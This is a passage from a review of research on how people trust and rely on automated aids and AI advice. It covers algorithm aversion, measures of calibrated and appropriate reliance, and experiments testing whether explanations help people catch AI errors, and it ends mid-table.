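Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, looked for the same effect with a system that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, a stand-in for luggage screening. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated no threat. When 95% of red cues were right, students also used the green ones. When only 75% of red cues were right, students made no measurable use of the green ones, although 90% of the green cues were right in both cases. Students' responses to red cues did not depend on how often the green cues were right.

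The students in this experiment saw a cue in every trial and learned afterwards whether their answer was correct, so false alarms were no more visible than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore doubt the simplest version of Dixon's explanation. They suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss, so any loss of trust would make them more careful when the system indicates all is well. Manzey and colleagues found no obvious effect of this kind in their four experiments, but had not designed them to detect it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that false alarms make people slower or less willing to respond to later alarms. Whether false alarms also stop people from relaxing when there is no alarm probably depends on the task.

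Wiczorek's students would also have done better to copy the cues. In the groups with the better cues, sensitivity (where 0 means guessing) rose from 0.88 and 1.18 in the blocks without cues to 2.05 and 2.39 with them, but the cues alone would have scored 3.03. The students gave the cues too little weight. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, studied the same inefficiency with aids that were right 93% of the time, comparing people's results with seven statistical models of how two decision makers might combine their answers.

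### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers studying judgement and forecasting have found similar behaviour outside control rooms. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when the algorithm outperforms humans. This pattern is called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people are more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

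The two findings may be compatible. Dzindolet's students expected far fewer errors from a machine than from a person, but were more likely to disuse the machine once they had worked with it. People could likewise favour an algorithm before they know how it performs and turn against it after seeing it fail. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) instead proposes that people avoid algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences, as in university admissions, and favour them when little is at stake, as in predicting which songs will be popular. This explanation is inferred from comparing the two papers, which also differ in other ways.

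Dzindolet and colleagues had made a similar prediction about combat, where people work hard because mistakes are lethal and may therefore prefer to do the task themselves. They mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had turned off their automated systems. But people also underused aids in experiments where only coupons or course credit were at stake, and those experiments did not vary the size of the reward.

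*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combines 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. On average, people preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought AI was more capable and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud, but resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

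This framework explains less about an operator choosing between the automation and their own judgement. Finding a soldier in a photograph requires no personal treatment, and many of Dzindolet's students knew that the detector was better at it, yet most of them relied on their own judgement. Comparing a machine with another person leaves out the operator's pride in their own work and wish for control. The meta-analysis also found that people showed more appreciation for AI in what they said than in what they did. Dzindolet's group found the same gap in 2002, when students rated automated aids highly but used them poorly.

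In another meta-analysis, of 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. They argue that people's resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. An average from two decades of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how a particular group of operators will treat a current system.

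More recent work finds both under-trust and over-trust. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, cites evidence that people abandon algorithms after minor mistakes. It also cites 2026 studies in which people gave algorithmic predictions too much weight, especially when a system appeared accurate. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), several experiments have found that people rely more on advice from systems they have seen perform well or have been told are accurate. Most of these experiments used advice in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and it remains unknown how people adjust their trust over repeated conversations.

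Giving people some control over an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists this among the main remedies, along with giving people a choice of how to train the algorithm and presenting it as taking individual characteristics into account. The control remedy fits Dzindolet's suggestion that people rely on themselves partly to feel in control. But if the algorithm is better than its users, many of their changes will make its answers worse. Letting people adjust the answers is worthwhile only if their changes do less harm than rejecting the algorithm altogether would.

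## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Designers usually aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do, because warning operators about over-trust can push some of them into under-trust. Muir wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, quote her but use "trust calibration" for the process of deciding, case by case, whether to accept a recommendation. An operator whose trust matches an aid's 99% accuracy still does not know whether its current recommendation is among the 1% that are wrong.

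*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. It reports that people often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance, which describes behaviour.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches an automated system's capability. Calibration is how closely trust corresponds to that capability. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function of the automation (functional specificity) or to its state at a particular time (temporal specificity).

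Suppose an aid diagnoses equal numbers of pump and valve faults, and we measure an operator's trust as the share of diagnoses they expect to be right. Each operator below fails in a different way.

| | Pump faults | Valve faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that are right | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Expected with poor calibration | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Expected with poor resolution | 72% | 68% | 70% |
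| Expected with poor functional specificity | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The operator with poor calibration knows how much better the aid is at pumps than at valves, but expects too much of it for both. The operator with poor resolution knows which diagnoses are better and is right about the average, but thinks the difference is four percentage points when it is 30. The operator with poor functional specificity trusts the aid as a single unit. If an upgrade raised its overall accuracy to 80%, this operator would expect 80% for both pumps and valves. Their trust in the whole system would have good calibration and resolution, but it would still be too low for pumps and too high for valves.

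The Royal Majesty officers' trust in the GPS receiver may have lacked temporal specificity, because it stayed high after the receiver's antenna cable had come loose.

Trust is easy to compare with capability when it is treated as an expected percentage, but questionnaires seldom allow this comparison. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Those who received advice without explanations gave an average rating of 4.45 to an AI that was right in half of the cases they saw, but the scale doesn't define which rating would have been correct for that accuracy.

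Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies that had tried to calibrate trust. They excluded studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how capable the system is. They included studies that checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. If people do, their trust has some resolution, but they could still trust both systems too much. Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what their results mean, and they found no field studies among the 96.

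### Why the right average level is not enough

Researchers can avoid the problem of scales by recording what operators do. Every decision to follow or override falls into one of four groups:

- Correct adherence is following a right decision.
- Detrimental adherence is following a wrong decision.
- Corrective override is overriding a wrong decision.
- Detrimental override is overriding a right decision.

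In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use these four counts, under slightly different names, to work out how reliance affects accuracy. For example, three operators might differ in how they use an aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| Operator | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override | Detrimental override | Appropriate decisions |
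|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of decisions at random | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows 76 right and 4 wrong decisions | 76 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 92 |

The first and third operators both follow the aid 80 times, exactly as often as it is right, but the third acts appropriately in 24 more cases. The difference is entirely due to discrimination. An operator who follows the aid 80 times could act appropriately in as few as 60 cases, by overriding it only when it is right, or in all 100, by overriding it only when it is wrong.

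Without discrimination, matching the rate of following to the aid's accuracy is a mistake. If the aid is right with probability a, and the operator follows a share f of its decisions at random, the expected share of appropriate decisions is

a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

For an aid that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 20% plus 60% of f, so following the aid in ten more cases adds six appropriate decisions. Such an operator does best by always following the aid. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this holds for yes/no decisions whenever the aid is right more than half the time.

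Overriding improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. The aid in the table makes 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, so the operator has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. In one comparison in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, participants who received no explanations overrode 40% of the wrong advice. At that rate, the operator would correct 8 of the aid's errors, and would be more accurate than the aid only by overriding fewer than 8 (10%) of its right decisions.

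Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 for the worst result possible at a given rate of following to 1 for the best. The third operator scores 0.8 and the first scores 0.2. But an operator who followed half of the decisions at random would score 0.5 despite being no better at discriminating than the first. The score therefore gives a fair comparison only between operators who follow the automation equally often.

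The counts treat all errors as equally harmful. When one kind of error does more harm than another, they need to be weighted by how much harm each kind does, as in the rule for a disagreement. The counts equal the number of correct final decisions only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, an operator can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

### Changes from a first answer to a final one

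An operator who follows an automated system's correct decision may have recognised that it was correct, or may have reached the same answer alone. To separate these possibilities, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer without advice, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. They count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, researchers cannot infer reliance when the two answers agree from the start.

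Schemmer and colleagues calculate two percentages. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Someone who never switches scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so neither figure means much alone.

Their experiment shows why. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it would be right on half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice,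 but people seem to have kept their own answers about 70% of the time whether or not they should have. Participants' accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

This method excludes cases where the person and the AI initially agree, so it also misses the errors they share. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many workplaces never ask for an independent first answer, and that people who have given one may become anchored to it. An operator who sees the recommendation immediately, like Daeunert's operator, may behave quite differently from one who answers first.

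The method also scores each choice by its outcome, so a well-founded switch to the aid's answer counts as over-reliance whenever the aid is wrong.

### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information (the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer) and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ. The appropriate level is the ideal decision-maker's reliance level.

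Suppose an operator and an aid disagree on 100 yes/no questions. The sensor readings are clear in 50 of them, and the aid is right in 45 of those. The readings are noisy in the other 50, and the aid is right in only 15. Always following the aid gives 60 correct decisions, and always overriding it gives 40. Following it on clear readings and overriding it on noisy ones gives 80. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50%, although the aid is right in 60% of the disagreements.

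Now suppose that the operator follows the aid in 40 of the clear cases and 30 of the noisy ones, without being able to tell right from wrong within either group. The expected result is 60 correct decisions, 20 fewer than the ideal. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate what a rational decision-maker would achieve if forced to follow just as often. With 70 cases to follow, that person would choose all 50 clear ones and 20 noisy ones, and get 72 right. The operator therefore loses 8 correct decisions by following too often and 12 by following in the wrong cases. In general,

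reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

where R is the ideal result, Rm the ideal result at the operator's own reliance level, B the operator's actual result, and R0 the better of always following and always overriding. In the example, the reliance loss is 40% and the discrimination loss is 60%.

The ideal decision-maker still makes 20 errors, including following the aid in the five clear cases where it is wrong. Those five fall under detrimental adherence in the four counts, but they are not evidence of poor judgement.

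Guo and colleagues argue that counting errors can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose an operator follows the 80%-accurate aid on a random 90 of 100 decisions. They follow 18 wrong decisions and override 8 right ones, so most of their errors look like over-reliance, and the remedy would seem to be following the aid less. Yet they get only 74 cases right, and would get 80 by always following it. Error counts can also be a poor guide to harm. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), over-reliance on hard tasks was less frequent with good AI (0.119) than with poor AI (0.280), but reliance errors did more harm (0.441 against 0.167). The simulated users with poor AI would have done badly on their own too, so their reliance errors made less difference.

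Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions and found that people had followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this had harmed their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling those participants to trust the AI less would have improved their results by almost nothing. In another experiment, where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, those who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure.

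The comparison depends on how accurately the researchers estimate what someone could have known. If every case is a different text or image, there are no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues' main analysis then gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which can make ordinary bad luck look like poor discrimination. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

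The framework also assumes that the final decision is either the person's answer or the AI's. This excludes compromises, which are common when the answer is a number, and does not account for checking. A large discrimination loss also does not show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

### Questionnaires, agreement and appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure reliance on AI advice. From 729 search results they kept 22 studies that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance, including over-reliance and under-reliance. Even in this selected group, the measures varied widely:

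| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Share of decisions that agree with the AI | 8 |
| Share of disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer | 8 |

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the AI, whether or not they should. In the 100-case example, the random operator and the discriminating one both agree with the aid 80% of the time. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their sample probably understates how often researchers use only these measures.

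Twenty of the 22 studies also recorded people's impressions, such as their confidence or how useful they found the AI. Five used a trust-in-automation scale and four used other ratings of perceived trust. Raees and Papangelis warn that such ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate, since people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Ratings are also a weak substitute for observing reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI did follow its advice more, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation. A questionnaire about general tendencies can even be misleading. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high for potential complacency detected more of the automation's failures than the others did (53.4% against 18.7%).

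Researchers also use the same word for different things. When someone with a wrong first answer switches to the AI's right one, most researchers would call it appropriate or correct reliance, but one group in the review calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Formulas for over-reliance differ too. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times, the AI is wrong in 20 of those cases, and the person accepts its answer in 10 of the 20. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides by all disagreements, which gives an over-reliance rate of 10%. Schemmer and colleagues divide by the cases where the AI was wrong, which gives 50%. Readers cannot compare these rates without knowing what the researchers divided by.

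The evidence also comes from a narrow range of people. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly paid online workers, and about half listed their participants or tasks as a limitation. Most studies covered single interactions rather than how reliance develops over time.

### Whether trust matters if behaviour is right

Asking whether operators' trust is calibrated may seem pointless if they follow the automation's right decisions and override its wrong ones, since only their behaviour affects the plant or the patient. People can also choose well without trust. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

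Improving trust does not always improve behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for behaviour that procedures cannot prescribe, and that it matters less in stable, well-structured work. Two operators might both follow an aid correctly through months of routine operation, one because it has been reliable in those conditions and the other because they believe it cannot fail. Their records would be identical until the conditions changed, when only the first would have a reason to start checking the aid.

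This reply explains convincingly why trust matters, but it does not justify using the questionnaires, which predict even ordinary reliance poorly. It better supports testing operators in unfamiliar situations. Such tests are especially necessary for very reliable automation, because an employer whose aid fails once a year has almost no corrective or missed overrides to count. A simulator can present many failures in a day, including failures of functions that have always worked, though operators who expect failures there may be more alert than they are at work.

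## What explanations do to trust and reliance

Designers often try to calibrate operators' trust by explaining how or why the automation reached a decision, or why it may err. In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) suggest explaining a factory robot through Lee and See's three bases of trust. The people working with it would learn that it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense people in its workspace (purpose), that it follows a programmed schedule (process), and that it places 90% of parts correctly (performance). Sanneman and Shah stress that the goal should be to match trust to what the robot can do, not to increase trust.

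The hope that explanations will calibrate trust rests on three claims:

- Operators distrust automation because they cannot understand it.
- An explanation gives them that understanding.
- Operators who understand the automation trust it when they should, and only then.

### Distrust and lack of understanding

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers with help from an automated contrast detector. The students considered the detector trustworthy at first, but came to distrust even reliable versions after seeing them make errors. The distrust therefore seems to have come from the errors rather than from a lack of understanding.

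In the third study, Dzindolet and colleagues told some students why the detector might err. The explanation increased these students' trust and reliance as much with inferior detectors as with superior ones. It reduced disuse but, in some conditions, created misuse. According to the abstract, trust and reliance rose "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The "perfect automation" schema could explain why the explanation raised trust, because students who knew why the detector might err no longer had to take an obvious mistake as a sign that it was broken. But they could not infer how often a detector fails from knowing why it sometimes does, so the explanation gave them no basis for trusting a good detector more than a bad one. In Lee and See's terms, the explanation raised trust without improving the resolution of that trust.

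Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested more directly whether people rely less on a model when they cannot see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the selling prices of apartments. In the first, about 1,000 of the 1,250 participants had help from a statistical model. Some saw the formula behind its predictions and others did not. The model used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. All versions made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation could affect how closely people followed them.

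People who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed the model no more closely. The difference in confidence disappeared in a second experiment with 750 people. Both groups would have done better to follow the model more closely, because on average their adjustments made its predictions worse.

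### Real and apparent understanding

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured understanding by asking people to guess the model's prediction before they saw it. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. A simple explanation can therefore help people understand a model, but a complete account of a complicated model may only confuse them.

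People can also feel that they understand when they do not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2019 experiment in which explanations with no useful content raised trust, and a 2021 experiment in which explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood a model. So people's ratings of an explanation are poor evidence that it works. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations, which show how a case would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, reported the best understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings do not show whether anyone became better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

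Whether people understand an AI system or only feel that they do also matters for performance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could discuss an AI's advice with an assistant that explained it. People who scored higher on a test of which features influenced the AI's advice made better decisions. People who found the explanations more useful, or reported more trust, switched to the AI's answer more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out, so neither rating was associated with better decisions overall. These are correlations, and people who do well on a test may be more careful, but the study also links the greater feeling of understanding to increased over-reliance.

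### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first experiment with two unusual apartments to test whether understanding a model helps people recognise its errors. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, even though a one-bedroom flat has little use for three, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure in the model's formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people given a black-box model.

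The second experiment gave the same result with prices scaled down to typical American levels. For the other unusual apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, people who saw the formula were not significantly closer to the model's prediction than people who didn't, although their estimates of the actual price were worse. The evidence that transparency makes people follow a model's errors therefore comes mainly from one extreme case.

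Two further experiments suggest why seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes. In the third, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and those who later saw the formula were better at correcting mistakes than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a message pointed out that the unusual apartments had peculiar layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the apartment itself. Operators also have less time to look at the plant when they study the automation's reasoning.

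### Explanations for an AI no better than its users

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, because people with an AI and its explanations did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI was usually much more accurate than its users. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that made people copy it more often would have helped them.

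To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Online workers, about 100 in each condition, judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned bonuses for high accuracy. In the review tasks, they could not earn these bonuses by copying the AI.

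One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the interface highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. No automated method available at the time could produce reasonable explanations for the test questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for each possible answer, including the wrong ones.

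Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the interface also highlighted the words behind that answer. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer persuaded people whether or not it was correct, so they became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

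Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the evidence on both sides when the AI was less confident. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews shown this way, so people who doubted it equally on all of them would overturn more right answers than wrong ones.

### Clinicians and a biased AI

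Professionals might make better use of explanations than online workers do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

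Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, then three with a standard AI model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
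| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. Explanations were supposed to protect them from the biased model, but the 2.3-point improvement could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

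The heatmaps contained evidence of the bias. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw bones highlighted when the question was about pneumonia had good reason to doubt the model. Like Manzey's students, who opened the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis, clinicians may have looked at this evidence without taking it in. They may also have been unsure how to read a heatmap.

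Experts do not seem to gain much from such explanations, even when the AI is good. The systematic review of medical imaging describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with it, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The second increase was not statistically significant.

### Used-car buyers with a better AI

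These older experiments used much simpler models than today's, and most reported how accurate people were without separating the reasons their accuracy improved. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a recent language model, GPT-5.1, and distinguished between people following advice more often and getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Nidhi Mishra and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology recruited 240 German-speaking adults who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not work in the trade. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, technical details and advice from the AI. Three car experts had decided the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice. The advice was right for 75% of the cars.

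The participants were divided into four groups of 60. One saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second saw that verdict and two separate ones, one based on the photographs and the other on the technical details. A third saw the overall verdict with a short written explanation, and the fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The table gives the results, with the rates of following calculated from the published counts.

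| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

The fullest display was a success if judged only by appropriate reliance, which here means the share of decisions in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. That share was 5.1 percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the overall verdict alone.

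If fuller displays helped people tell right advice from wrong, the gap between how often they followed each would grow. It grew by 1.3 points, from 11.5 with the simplest display to 12.8 with the fullest. Compared with the simplest display, the fullest led people to follow right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.3 points more often. In every 100 decisions, they followed about seven more right verdicts and about two more wrong ones. They made more correct decisions overall because the AI was right three times out of four.

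If participants had followed both right and wrong advice 9.3 points more often, the overall rate of following would have been the same as observed, and appropriate reliance would have risen by about 4.6 points. Nearly all of the 5.1-point gain can therefore be explained without participants getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. Had they ignored the photographs, details and explanations and always followed the AI, their appropriate reliance would have been higher still, at 75%.

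If people kept following right and wrong advice at the rates in the table, the fullest display would make their decisions worse with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time. Even with the AI in the experiment, the display would do more harm than good if wrongly following the AI's advice was more than about 3.5 times as bad as wrongly overriding it. An operator guarding against an explosion would face consequences that unequal, though a buyer choosing a car might not.

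The effect of explanations across all four groups was statistically significant, though not by much (one-sided p = 0.025), and the effect of the separate verdicts was not significant. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a change well within chance. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice, so the results do not establish that explanations affected only how people responded to right advice. Each group saw only 240 wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

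When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate of following right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

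The study's design limits what it can show about disagreement as a warning, because participants never found out whether their answers were right. People might learn to use conflicting verdicts in a system where such verdicts do predict errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest that both kinds of display failed to improve discrimination because they described how the AI reached its verdict without providing new evidence about the car.

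### What meta-analyses find

Meta-analyses cover many more tasks, but they combine studies that measured different things. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations did not change this second result.

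*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find, select and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The latest run pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included a figure for AI alone, and in these, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

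Studies in which the AI provided an explanation reported larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it could also arise if explanations made people follow a superior AI more often, as in the used-car experiment. The gains were indeed larger when the AI was better than the people. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar advantage for explanations when the comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

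The researchers also call the comparison exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The pooled results include improvements in speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the effects varied greatly between experiments. An explanation that helps someone write a better essay does not necessarily help an operator decide whether to trust an alarm. The AI agents may also have introduced errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

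Raees and Papangelis's review is more relevant to the operator's problem because it includes only experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies, they count seven in which an intervention, such as an explanation, had a positive effect, five in which it had a negative effect, and six with no explicit effect. This count doesn't reflect the size of each effect, but it gives designers little reason to assume that adding an explanation will help.

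### What differed when explanations helped

Some explanations have helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined explanations that sometimes contained inconsistencies. According to Mishra and colleagues, these inconsistencies reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. They gave participants who read carefully a clue to whether a particular answer was right.

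Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its explanations contain contradictions for 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The chance that the AI is right falls to 50% if an operator finds a contradiction, but rises only to about 79% if there is none. An explanation that sounds equally convincing for right and wrong answers should leave the chance at 75%, but in several of these experiments people followed the AI more often when it gave such explanations.

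A clue that the AI is wrong is useful only if the person can recognise it. In Bansal's experiment, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy on book reviews by 5% in the cases where the AI was wrong, but the same kind of highlighting did harm on beer reviews. Most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these clear errors and learned to rely on the AI less, despite the persuasive effect of the explanations. One participant reported becoming cautious because the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points. Jabbour's clinicians also had evidence, in a heatmap, that the AI was focusing on the wrong things, but it did not help them much.

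Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews is another partial success. Mishra and colleagues report that showing people which words had influenced the AI made them more likely to switch to its answer when it was right, and no less likely to keep their own right answer when it was wrong. This is better than making people follow the AI more often whether or not it is right, but it did not help them catch more of its errors.

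Feedback may help people learn what an explanation is worth. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people and AI together with the better of the two alone:

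| What participants received | Results pooled | Difference in standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
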